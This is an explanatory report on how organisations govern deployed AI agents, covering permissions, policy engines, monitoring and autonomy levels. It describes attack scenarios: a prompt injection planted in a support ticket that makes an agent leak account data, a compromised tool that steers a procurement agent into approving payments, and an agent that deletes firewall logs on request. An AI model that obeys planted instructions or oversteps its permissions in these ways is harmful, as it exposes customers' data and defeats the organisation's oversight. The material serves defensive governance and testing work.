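# Governing autonomous AI agents in organisations: policies, limits on autonomy, and staffing

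## AI agents in organisations and what governing them involves

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal set by a person. It uses software tools to do things like search a database, change a customer's record, send an email or run a program. Governing agents means deciding which tasks to give them, which data and systems they may access, and who monitors them, and revisiting those decisions when an agent changes. The organisation that uses an agent, called the deployer, is responsible for these decisions whether it built the agent or bought it.

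### How widely organisations use agents

The fullest recent figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share hardly changed and stands at 22 per cent. An organisation needs to be scaling agents in only one function to count towards these figures, and the shares within any single function are much smaller: 12 per cent in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Among respondents from the large organisations, 27 per cent reported no use of agents, as did 41 per cent of those from the smaller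 ones.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* draws on respondents from 97 nations. Of the roughly 1,500 who described their own use of AI at work, 654 held C-level posts. The figures therefore measure what executives believe about their organisations rather than how many agents are running.

Two other surveys measured how extensively companies use agents. Deloitte questioned 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 42 per cent were testing small numbers of agents, 43 per cent were expanding them across functions, and 15 per cent had several agents working together at scale. These shares total 100 per cent, so Deloitte seems to have left out companies with no agents, and its numbers are not directly comparable with McKinsey's. Dataiku,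 which sells an AI platform, paid for the newest survey, from October 2026, which covers 685 chief information officers in eight countries. The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) reports that 9 per cent of them said they run more than 500 agents.

### Two official texts

Singapore was the first to introduce a governance framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed it, and the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable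 for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The framework has four dimensions: assessing and bounding the risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls and processes in place, and enabling users to use agents responsibly.

The second text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. This too is advice, and it carries a disclaimer that the material is general. The agencies sort the risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability)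 and list practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Their guidance is more cautious than the first text, and they would keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now.

Data protection regulators in France, Britain and Spain have also published on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, but only the Singaporean and six-agency texts cover the whole of a deployer's task. Both are more useful as guidance than as evidence, because IMDA's case studies describe companies' own deployments, largely in terms favourable to the companies, and the six agencies illustrate risks with invented scenarios.

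### The parts of an agent

One of IMDA's cases shows what an agent consists of. Dayos, a Singapore-based business automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. An employee might, for example, tell such an agent that she cannot get into the payroll system.

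The *model*, a language model, reads her message. It reads it together with the agent's *instructions*, a text in ordinary language that sets out the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. From its *memory*, which holds information from earlier sessions, the agent retrieves a note that she changed her phone last week. Next comes *planning*: the model writes out the steps it intends to take, which here are to look up her account, find out why it is locked, propose a remedy and close the ticket. Each step needs a *tool*. One tool reads the staff directory, another resets passwords, a third updates the ticket. (Agents often reach their tools through a shared technical standard, or protocol, of which the Model Context Protocol, MCP, is the best known.)

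Two further parts, *controls* and *logging*, keep the agent in bounds. Controls limit what it can do. For example, an access control might let the reset tool work on ordinary accounts but not administrators' accounts, and a rule might require a person to approve certain steps. Logging records what the agent did and why. At Dayos, an agent handles password resets without an engineer. It proposes a reset, the employee confirms or objects, and the agent adjusts until the request is closed. Each action is logged with the reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.

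Now suppose the directory shows nothing wrong with her password, but somebody has removed her permission to use payroll. The same request now requires a change of permissions, which Dayos leaves to people, so the agent should hand over the ticket. Nobody could have told from her message alone which problem she had. This is typical of the work agents do, because the risky step often becomes apparent only when the agent is halfway through.

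### Action-space and autonomy

How far an agent can go depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which are easily confused. Its action-space is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. An agent that can write to internal databases or call outside services has a larger action-space than one confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have the largest, since they can do nearly anything a person at the same machine could. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides and acts without a person's involvement. Requiring the agent to follow a detailed procedure or get approval for its steps reduces its autonomy. Some deployers divide autonomy into numbered levels.

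IMDA illustrates the four combinations with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write, cannot reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

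The top-right and bottom-left cells show two different ways of making an agent safer. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely one is. An agent that can read everything and write nothing may draw a wrong conclusion or expose something confidential, but it cannot delete the files, even if its supervisor is inattentive. The agent in the top-right cell can delete them, and if approvals are the only safeguard, its safety depends on the person who grants them. A helpdesk that lacks the staff to read each request carefully should therefore reduce the agent's action-space first.

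Only 10 per cent of organisations let AI agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's agreement, according to a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. The Russian trade site Sostav reported the survey in *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

### Why existing rules do not fit unchanged

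Every sizeable organisation already has rules for software and rules for staff. An AI agent is software that does some of the work of staff, so organisations may be tempted to govern it with only one of these sets of rules.

Testing gives less assurance about an agent than about other software. Rules for software rely on testing because they assume that a program that passes today will do the same thing tomorrow unless somebody changes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions, because the model's output is partly random, the surrounding text it takes in varies, and the systems it works on change. Tests can therefore help estimate an agent's failure rate, but they cannot guarantee that its next run will succeed. If an agent mishandles one ticket in 200, fifty independent test runs will show no fault about 78 per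 cent of the time, yet a helpdesk with a thousand tickets a month should expect five failures.

Rules for staff depend partly on supervision. A manager notices when a new colleague does something odd, usually before much harm is done. But agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and an early mistake carries into later steps. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads to a series of wrong orders further down a supply chain.

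Employers also rely on staff to use judgement, mostly without putting it in the rules. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to change files so that it can do so. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Most technicians would at least wonder why a colleague wanted the security logs gone, even without a written rule. For an agent, the organisation has to write the rule or, better, remove the permission to delete logs.

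An employer can discipline or dismiss a technician who wipes the logs, and the technician knows it. Neither sanction has any effect on an agent, and responsibility stays with the deployer and the people who oversee the agent. The systems used to trace responsibility were also designed for people. IMDA observes that login systems are typically built for one identifiable person with a fixed set of permissions, whereas an agent may act for many people with different permissions and may start other agents to do parts of the job.

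Organisations can build on their existing controls to govern agents. The agencies want agents covered by an organisation's existing cyber security framework because, they argue, agents are IT systems like any other, and IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar. Existing techniques do seem to carry over. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, is an old rule for human accounts and works at least as well for agents. However, the deployer has to replace any reliance on a program being predictable or a person being answerable for their actions.

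### The lifecycle of a deployed agent

Decisions about governing an agent come in a rough order, from the first proposal to switching the agent off. Three kinds recur: policy (what the organisation allows), restriction (what the agent can technically do) and staffing (who does the work left to people).

Choosing the use case is mainly a matter of policy, and IMDA assigns it to senior leaders, who define the permitted uses and the limits on data access. They weigh how much error the task tolerates and whether a mistake can be undone. A meeting is easy to reschedule, for example, but an email to a customer can't be unsent. They may decide that no agent is needed. IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based workflows suit some tasks better, and the agencies suggest asking whether a low-value process needs to exist. The organisation must also decide who owns the agent, which is its first staffing decision.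 The accountancy firm PwC makes a "use case owner" accountable for the responsible use of an agent that drafts internal reports in Singapore, even though a different team builds and maintains it.

The next step is to set permissions, which account for most of the restrictions on an agent. The agent gets its own identity, tied to a person or department, and access to only the tools and data it needs. IMDA adds that, as a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

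Testing has to cover an agent's actions as well as its answers. It has to check whether the agent calls the right tool with the right inputs, whether it asks for approval when it should, and whether its restrictions hold. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested the restrictions in the internal agent system of City Developments, a Singapore property company. Its testers logged in through seven user accounts with access to different business areas and, over several turns, steered the conversation towards data that the account was not allowed to see. For instance, a user from the property side would ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue.

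A phased release then limits the damage from problems the tests missed. In October 2025 GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave two coding agents to its own employees. They could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to external tools through MCP. During this first phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, and outside contractors will follow. In a phased release like this, access widens as the controls mature, starting with the users the organisation can most easily train.

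Monitoring a running agent is largely a staffing question. Software can raise an alert when an agent tries to open a system it isn't authorised to use or calls the same tool too many times, but the deployer must decide who reads the alert, how soon, and whether the agent stops in the meantime. Agents also produce more logs than anyone can read, so the deployer must decide which ones to leave unread.

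A new version of the model, a new tool, a change in the law or repeated odd behaviour can prompt an organisation to review its earlier decisions about an agent. IMDA suggests matching the depth of the review to the change, with a light check for a reworded instruction and a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy.

Retiring agents gets the least attention in both texts, with only a few clauses about identities. IMDA wants a central system that tracks every agent's identity and permissions, so that the organisation can remove agents it no longer needs. The six agencies recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any that are missing from it. This work is dull and easy to put off because an abandoned agent usually causes no trouble. But its credentials may still give access to the payroll system, and its owner may have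 left the organisation.

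## What a policy for an agent is and how it is enforced

Most decisions in an agent's lifecycle end up in a policy, a word people use for three different things. A *written policy* is a rule in a document for people to follow. An *instruction in the prompt* is text given to the model along with its task, such as "never email customer data outside the company". An *enforced rule* is one that software applies to an agent's action before or while it happens. An organisation can have any one of these without the others, so a manager who says "we have a policy on that" may mean a document that no agent has ever received.

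### One rule in three forms

For example, a company might have a rule that customer data must not leave the company, and a customer service agent that reads support tickets, looks up accounts and replies by email.

As a written policy, the rule guides the people who set up the agent but has no direct effect on the agent. It also relies on readers to fill its gaps. A new employee understands that emailing Mrs Tan her own balance is part of the job and that emailing a friend everyone's balances is a breach, although both emails take customer data out of the company. A harder case arises when a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier receives every ticket the agent reads and the policy may not make clear whether that counts as leaving the company. Somebody has to decide such cases before anyone can put the rule into a prompt or a program.

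If the rule is written as an instruction in the prompt, it does reach the agent, and its author can explain the exceptions in ordinary language. Models mostly follow such instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with context files, which are instruction files loaded at the start of a session. The agents generally followed the instructions, although the files made tasks longer and more expensive without a statistically significant effect on success. A rule against leaks has to be more reliable than that. An agent that sends 10,000 messages a month and follows the rule in 99.9 per cent of them will still break it about ten times a month.

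Attackers can also make an instruction in the prompt fail. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a support ticket containing planted instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent retrieves the ticket, follows the planted instructions and discloses account data. The company's own instruction was in the prompt all along, but a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely and has no mechanism to stop it.

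The simplest enforced rule is to remove the agent's email tool. The agent then can't email anything out, whatever a ticket contains, but it can't answer customers either. A filter that looks for account numbers in outgoing messages is less drastic, but it may still block the reply to Mrs Tan, and it will miss a sentence about "the client in Bedok who is behind on her mortgage". Enforced rules tend to block legitimate actions or miss some of the ways information can leak. However, they fail the same way each time, so testers have a fair chance of finding the fault.

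### What developers put in instruction files

The best evidence on what people write in agents' instructions comes from open-source programming. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 context files, which hold such instructions, from 1,925 public code repositories. Two inspectors read a random sample of 332 files, marking which of 16 kinds of instruction each file contained. Testing procedures appeared in 75.9 per cent of the sampled files, implementation details such as coding style in 70.8 per cent, and security in 14.8 per cent.

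*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) gives a slightly different version of this finding, stating that the files specify governance and security constraints in only 14.5 per cent of cases. In the original study, 14.5 per cent is the figure for instructions about performance. The change of label matters more than the difference between the two percentages, which is a single file in a sample of 332. The study had no category for governance and did not count governance rules such as approval requirements or limits on data access.

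Even the security figure is weak evidence of how well anyone controls these agents. A project may enforce security through permissions or automatic checks on new code, and so have no reason to repeat the rules in the prompt. The sample also covers only public coding projects, and a bank's customer service agent may have different instructions. Still, developers seem to write these files mainly to make agents productive, so an organisation that wants its rules in them will probably have to add them deliberately.

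### Fixed limits before prompts

IMDA advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits, which always give the same result for the same input. If an agent should not use a tool, the tool's access controls should refuse the call or accept only read requests. If the agent must follow a set procedure, developers should build the sequence into the workflow instead of describing it in the prompt. IMDA reasons that agents may bypass or "forget" prompt instructions and that users word them differently, whereas a system-level control is the same for everyone.

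One of its cases illustrates this preference. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a library of company documents. Early versions gave wrong answers because they drew on expired documents. The developers recorded each document's version and expiry date and had software select only the current ones, rather than relying on the agent to check the dates.

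Fixed rules don't suit every risk. For example, nobody can list all harmful messages in advance, and IMDA accepts that a model-based safeguard may work best there. Action classifiers, which judge an agent's proposed actions in place of a human approver, are safeguards of this kind. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review where an organisation relies on less predictable limits. For customer data, it is sensible to set a fixed rule for where the agent can send anything, and to use a model, if at all, to check the wording of messages to those permitted destinations.

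### Identity and authority

Software can refuse an agent's request only if it can identify which agent is asking and on whose behalf. If several agents share one key, nobody can tell from the logs which agent did what, and anyone who steals the key gets the access of all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to be a separate principal, the security term for anything that can hold permissions, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

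IMDA accepts a supervising agent, a person or a department as the owner of an agent's identity. A named person is the best choice, because a supervising agent cannot be held accountable and departments get reorganised. IMDA also proposes recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

The agent's permissions should expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and should not be transferable. They should also not exceed the permissions of the person who delegates the work, so an agent with many users needs different access for different requests. When a sales clerk asks for a revenue report, the agent can open only what the clerk can open, but when the finance director asks, it can open more. This is hard to do in systems built around fixed permissions. The agencies would also forbid an agent to change its own privileges, and would let it delegate without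 approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, describes a strict version of this in IMDA's collection. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential. It specifies the employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Every action passes through a sealed hardware environment, which checks it against the credential and blocks anything outside those terms. Salaries and bank details stay inside that environment, and the agent works with reference numbers. If the design works as described, an attacker who manipulates the agent cannot make it reveal salaries, because the agent never receives them.

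The agencies also recommend central policy decision points that evaluate each action. They describe a support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent. The agent continues to rely on the stored "allow" decisions and opens account functions that should have required a fresh check.

Even a check at each action can miss an approval that is no longer valid. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may still have permission to use a tool after the decision to use it in a particular case has ceased to be valid. Suppose a supervisor approves a $400 refund on Monday, the customer's bank reverses the original charge on Tuesday, and the agent pays the refund on Wednesday. The permission check succeeds because the agent is still authorised to issue refunds. The paper's remedy is to compare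 the approval record with the current facts of the case just before the agent acts.

### The confused deputy

The agencies' procurement scenario combines several of these weaknesses. An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look normal because every entry carries the identity of a trusted agent.

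Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. An attacker who lacks authority tricks a program that has authority into acting for them, and so doesn't need to break into the payment system.

A check on each payment has to take account of where the request came from. Stronger authentication would not have helped, because the agent really was the procurement agent, and neither would a check that tested only whether that agent may approve payments. For a request from an employee, the cap at the employee's own permissions takes account of the source, so a junior buyer who cannot approve a $50,000 order cannot get the agent to approve it. The cap is less useful against the compromised tool, because text that a tool returns has no permissions of its own and reaches the model mixed in with everything else the model reads. In that case it is safer to give the agent less authority, for instance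 by letting it prepare payments but not release them.

### When two permitted steps break a rule

All these checks apply to one action at a time, but some rules depend on the order of several actions. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but emailing an outsider straight after reading the database may leak data. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles a report from customer records, financial data and competitors' prices and then emails it outside the company. Whether the email is acceptable depends on what the agent read beforehand, which standard access control does not take into account.

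They propose to treat a rule as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class. P is the path so far, an ordered list of the agent's completed steps, with the type, input and output of each. The proposed next step is s, which has no output yet. Σ is a record, shared across all the organisation's agents, of facts such as which agent has read which category of data. The function returns the probability that taking step s would break the rule. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

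A program called the policy engine intercepts each proposed step, evaluates every rule and combines the results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The score is 1 if any rule returns 1 and 0 if all of them return 0. Depending on thresholds the organisation sets, the engine allows the step, pauses it (to request approval, for example) or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation tries to maximise useful work across all its agents while keeping the expected number of rule-breaking tasks within a budget, B. The objective has to include useful work because otherwise an engine that blocked everything would meet it perfectly.

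Access control is a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step. It returns 0 for steps on the permitted list and 1 for all others. A prompt is not such a function because it doesn't evaluate anything.

Checking a program's steps as it runs is an older idea than AI agents. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* lists several precursors, including security automata and usage control, which keeps checking conditions after access begins. Kaptein and colleagues' model adds the shared record, and their information-barrier case shows what the record is for.

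A financial firm has to keep the staff who advise on pending deals apart from the staff who trade, and it has to separate their agents in the same way. Suppose the advisory agent has permission to read deal files and to delegate tasks to the trading agent.

1. The advisory agent proposes to read the file on a pending deal. The access rule returns 0. The barrier rule also returns 0, because Σ contains nothing about this agent yet. The score is 0 and the agent reads the file. The engine then records in Σ that the agent has accessed the advisory side of the barrier.
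2. The agent proposes to ask the trading agent for a market summary. The access rule returns 0 again, since delegation is permitted. The barrier rule now returns 1, because Σ shows access to one side and the proposed step involves the other. The score is 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, and the engine blocks the step.

Without the first step, the second would have gone ahead.

In a sequence this short, the agent's own path would have been enough to catch the problem. The shared record is needed when another agent read the file and passed on what it learned. But Kaptein and colleagues keep the record's entries for each active task, so an agent with long-term memory could carry knowledge of the deal into its next task after the entry has lapsed. A deployer would have to make the entries last as long as the agent's memory. In the commercial product the paper describes, made by the Dutch company Kyvvu,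 updates to the shared record can also lag, so the product may miss violations when many agents act at once.

### Who supplies the probabilities

Kaptein and Khan, who work at Kyvvu, acknowledge in their paper that its product treats the outputs of its rules as indicators of severity, not as measured probabilities.

Kaptein and colleagues' rule against data leaks produces a score, not a probability. When the agent's next step would send data outside, the rule divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. For an agent that has read a level-3 customer record on a four-level scale, it returns 0.75. That number is the sensitivity level somebody gave the record, expressed as a fraction, and doesn't mean that three in four such emails leak something. Real probabilities would require a large collection of past runs in which people had marked the violations,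 which Kaptein and colleagues say does not exist at the scale needed. An organisation would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Until then, a budget of B = 0.1 is not a forecast of 0.1 violating tasks.

The formula for combining rules gives the probability of at least one violation only if the rules are independent, and often they won't be. If two rules each return 0.5 because of the same doubtful recipient, the combined score is 0.75, though the true chance may still be 0.5. Low scores also add up, so twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which could stop a step that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this build-up and say that the tools to manage it in large sets of rules do not exist yet.

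Most of these difficulties disappear if the rules return only 0 or 1. Six of the paper's eight example rules already do, and according to the paper, most rules that organisations need probably will too. The formula then blocks a step if any rule forbids it. A deployer can therefore adopt the four inputs, which are enough for the information-barrier case, and leave out the probabilities until the data for them is available.

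Organisations still need a way to handle doubtful cases. *SARC* (2026) presents another framework and describes the two as largely complementary. It sorts rules into hard constraints, soft constraints and escalations, and assigns each class its own point of enforcement. For now, this classification is probably more useful to a compliance officer than a decimal score.

### What enforcement costs

Kaptein and colleagues expect their engine to add modest overhead, but did not measure it. Two other papers report figures from their own reference implementations. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), evaluating a policy takes less than 50 microseconds. A complete governed task, with validation, access tokens and an audit log, takes 33.3 milliseconds longer than an ungoverned one, or about 1.1 per cent of a three-second model call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance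 of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that decisions take less than 10 microseconds if the software making them runs next to the agent rather than across a network.

These figures measure the time it takes to apply a rule once the facts are known, but establishing the facts can take much longer. The five-plane paper lists classifying individual records as its main remaining concern about delay. The 33.3 milliseconds exclude all model calls, including those made by validators. If a model has to read each outgoing email to decide whether it contains customer data, a three-second call adds about 90 times as much delay as the rest of the enforcement. Labelling data when the company stores it, rather than when an agent tries to send it, avoids most of that delay.

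The engine is also a single point of failure. If it breaks down, the organisation must either stop all its agents or let them run without rules. Where a regulator requires guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping the agents, so an organisation that depends on its agents will need a backup engine.

A policy engine can't enforce anything if the agent can bypass it. In some systems the agent chooses whether to call the engine. In others every action must pass through the engine, and only these systems provide enforcement that anyone can verify. Even then, an agent that can write and run code may be able to contact a service directly, so it also needs a sandbox. A buyer should ask the vendor which kind of system it is selling. The pharmaceutical company MSD is building its enforcement layer into the gateway for its AI systems and will not enable higher levels of autonomy until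 that layer is in place.

### A rule that software can read

Languages for such rules predate AI agents. XACML, a standard from 2005, and the newer Rego and Cedar all keep permission rules separate from the applications they govern. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agents from the vendor SuperAgentX, builds on Cedar. A request consists of the principal who makes it, the action, the resource it concerns and the context. The evaluation returns a decision and *obligations*, which are steps that must accompany the decision, such as making an entry in the audit log or requesting human approval.

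In that form, the rule on customer data might look like this (the notation is only an illustration and does not belong to any product):

```
rule:         customer-data-outbound, version 3
owner:        head of data protection
principal:    any agent in customer service
action:       send_email, upload_file
resource:     any recipient outside the company
context:      highest sensitivity read in this task >= 3
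decision:     block
obligations:  log the request; notify the data protection desk
```

Almost every line of a policy's code specifies something that the written policy left open. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a library of templates for common rules, so that a compliance officer can fill in the sensitivity level or the list of actions without having to program.

An exception added as a separate rule conflicts with the rule it is meant to relax. Suppose customer service adds a rule that lets the agent email customers their own data. The existing rule would still block the reply to Mrs Tan, while the new one would allow it. XACML resolves such conflicts with combining algorithms chosen in advance, such as one under which any block overrides an allow. In the model of Kaptein and colleagues, a block always overrides an allow, because no rule can lower a score that another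 has raised. The exception therefore has to be written into the blocking rule, so that it applies only when the recipient is not the customer whose record the agent read.

Instructions in a prompt have no such mechanism. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 changes to context files and found that 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. An old instruction can easily remain beside a newer one that contradicts it, and no one can predict which of them the model will follow.

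A missing rule is harder to notice than a conflict between rules. If no rule covers a newly added tool, every function in the path model returns 0 and the engine allows the action. A rule that lists the permitted actions closes this gap because it returns 1 for any action not on the list. IMDA likewise recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts a new action that no approval policy covers.

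Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in flag-only mode, in which the engine logs its scores without acting on them. The organisation compares the results with a representative sample of its agents' runs to look for conflicts, where rules give different results for the same step, and gaps, where no specific rule covers a step.

But a log contains only what agents have already tried, so testers also need to attempt forbidden actions. They might plant an instruction in a test ticket and see whether the agent will send an invented customer's record to an outside address by email, file upload or calendar invitation. The example rule above lists only emails and uploads, so it would let the invitation through if the agent has permission to create calendar events.

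## Levels of autonomy and how they are assigned

Enforced rules determine what an agent may never do. The organisation must still decide how much of the remaining work the agent may do without a person. That decision should not depend on the agent's ability alone, just as companies don't set their employees' authority by ability alone. A capable accountant may still need a second signature on a large payment, even if nobody doubts her competence.

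### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. Each agent gets two ratings. Its capability level describes what it can do:

- **C1** agents return a result when called, like a model that labels objects in a camera image.
- **C2** agents reason well enough to help a person decide.
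- **C3** agents plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined, such as analysing a particular dataset.
- **C4** agents work out the tasks themselves from a goal, such as producing a market report.
- **C5** agents run a whole operation for long periods, monitoring it and adapting as they go.

The second rating, from A1 to A5, is the level of autonomy the organisation allows. It can't exceed the agent's capability level, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. If reviewers find the risk at a given level unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

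Two ExxonMobil systems operate one level below their ceilings. The first maintains a data platform that takes in readings from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to fix gaps in the data, it finds them, works out the cause from job logs and starts a job to fill them. Each of its component agents rates C3, but together they pursue a goal over several steps, so the system rates C4. The company limits it to A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt downstream data.

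The second system answers questions for oilfield engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It rates C3, and the company limits it to giving advice (A2). There is no independent record to check its answers against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues present the two deployments as evidence that their framework manages risk effectively. But they don't report error rates or incidents for either system, so the deployments are better evidence that reviewers can apply the ratings than that the ratings prevent harm.

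### Two five-level scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It illustrates the scale with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the agent's model and tools the same throughout.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when called, for instance by summarising a report the user has opened. It can suggest actions but needs approval to carry them out.
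2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the work and do their parts in parallel. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. Both see a shared record of progress, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
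4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The allowed autonomy levels of Zheng and colleagues also describe a person's role, but they take account of what could go wrong:

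| Level | The person's role | What the agent may do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1**, "hands on" | Does the task, calling the agent for single steps | Bounded tasks on request | The person corrects the error directly |
| **A2**, "instructions on" | Gives instructions, decides and acts | Advise only | The person can reject bad advice, though it may still mislead them |
| **A3**, "eyes on" | Supervises | Multi-step work, provided its actions have approval, are reversible or come with a way to mitigate the damage | Supervision and reversal |
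| **A4**, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits beforehand and handles exceptions | Open-ended work, including irreversible actions, without approval of each step | The quality of the goals and limits |
| **A5**, "mind off" | Sets policy | Make and carry out decisions across the organisation within that policy | The organisation's governance |

They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

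The same number can mean different things on the two scales. An agent that pays refunds of up to $500 itself but needs a signature for larger ones is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user is an approver. On the ExxonMobil scale it is at A3, because A4 means that nobody approves individual actions. A manager who reads "level 4" in a vendor's brochure and sets the agent up as A4 would remove the signature requirement. The scales also differ at level 2, where a collaborator agent carries out tasks of its own and an A2 agent only advises.

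The scales also rate simple tools differently. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, whereas the ExxonMobil scheme would cap a basic tool at A1. The "user" on Feng and colleagues' scale may also be another AI agent, so an agent can have an approver with no person involved.

Zheng and colleagues object that the user-role scale offers no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it a given level of autonomy. This is a fair objection for a deployer deciding what to permit, but it matters less to the developers for whom Feng and colleagues mainly wrote, who design the controls a user will see. An organisation can use either scale if it writes the full description next to the level number, including whether the approver is a person.

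### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

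To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. If it fell short, the evaluator would add approvals and rejections (level 4), then advice (level 3), and continue until the agent reached that rate.

This procedure does not reliably distinguish an agent designed to wait for approval from one that is too weak to succeed alone. Both could receive a level 4 rating, but only the first would reliably stop before paying the wrong supplier. The outside body would also need to test whether the agent ever acts without the required approval.

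Deployers may also be unable to rely on a vendor's certificate. A certificate would hold for one set of technical specifications and one operating environment, and a change to either could invalidate it. Deployers normally change both when they connect a bought agent to their own systems. Feng and colleagues suggest faster renewal for minor changes, but giving an agent access to a company's payment system is not a minor change.

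### Scoring the risk of a task

Neither scale includes a method for calculating risk, and ExxonMobil's reviewers use the company's existing questionnaires. IMDA offers a list of factors to start from. Five increase the impact of a failure: a low tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, a wide scope of action, and actions that are hard to reverse. Another five make a failure more likely: more autonomy, a more complex task, exposure to external systems, an agent that an outside party supplies or runs, and a more complex system, such as several agents handing work to one another. External systems are on both lists because an agent can disrupt them and attackers can reach the agent through them.

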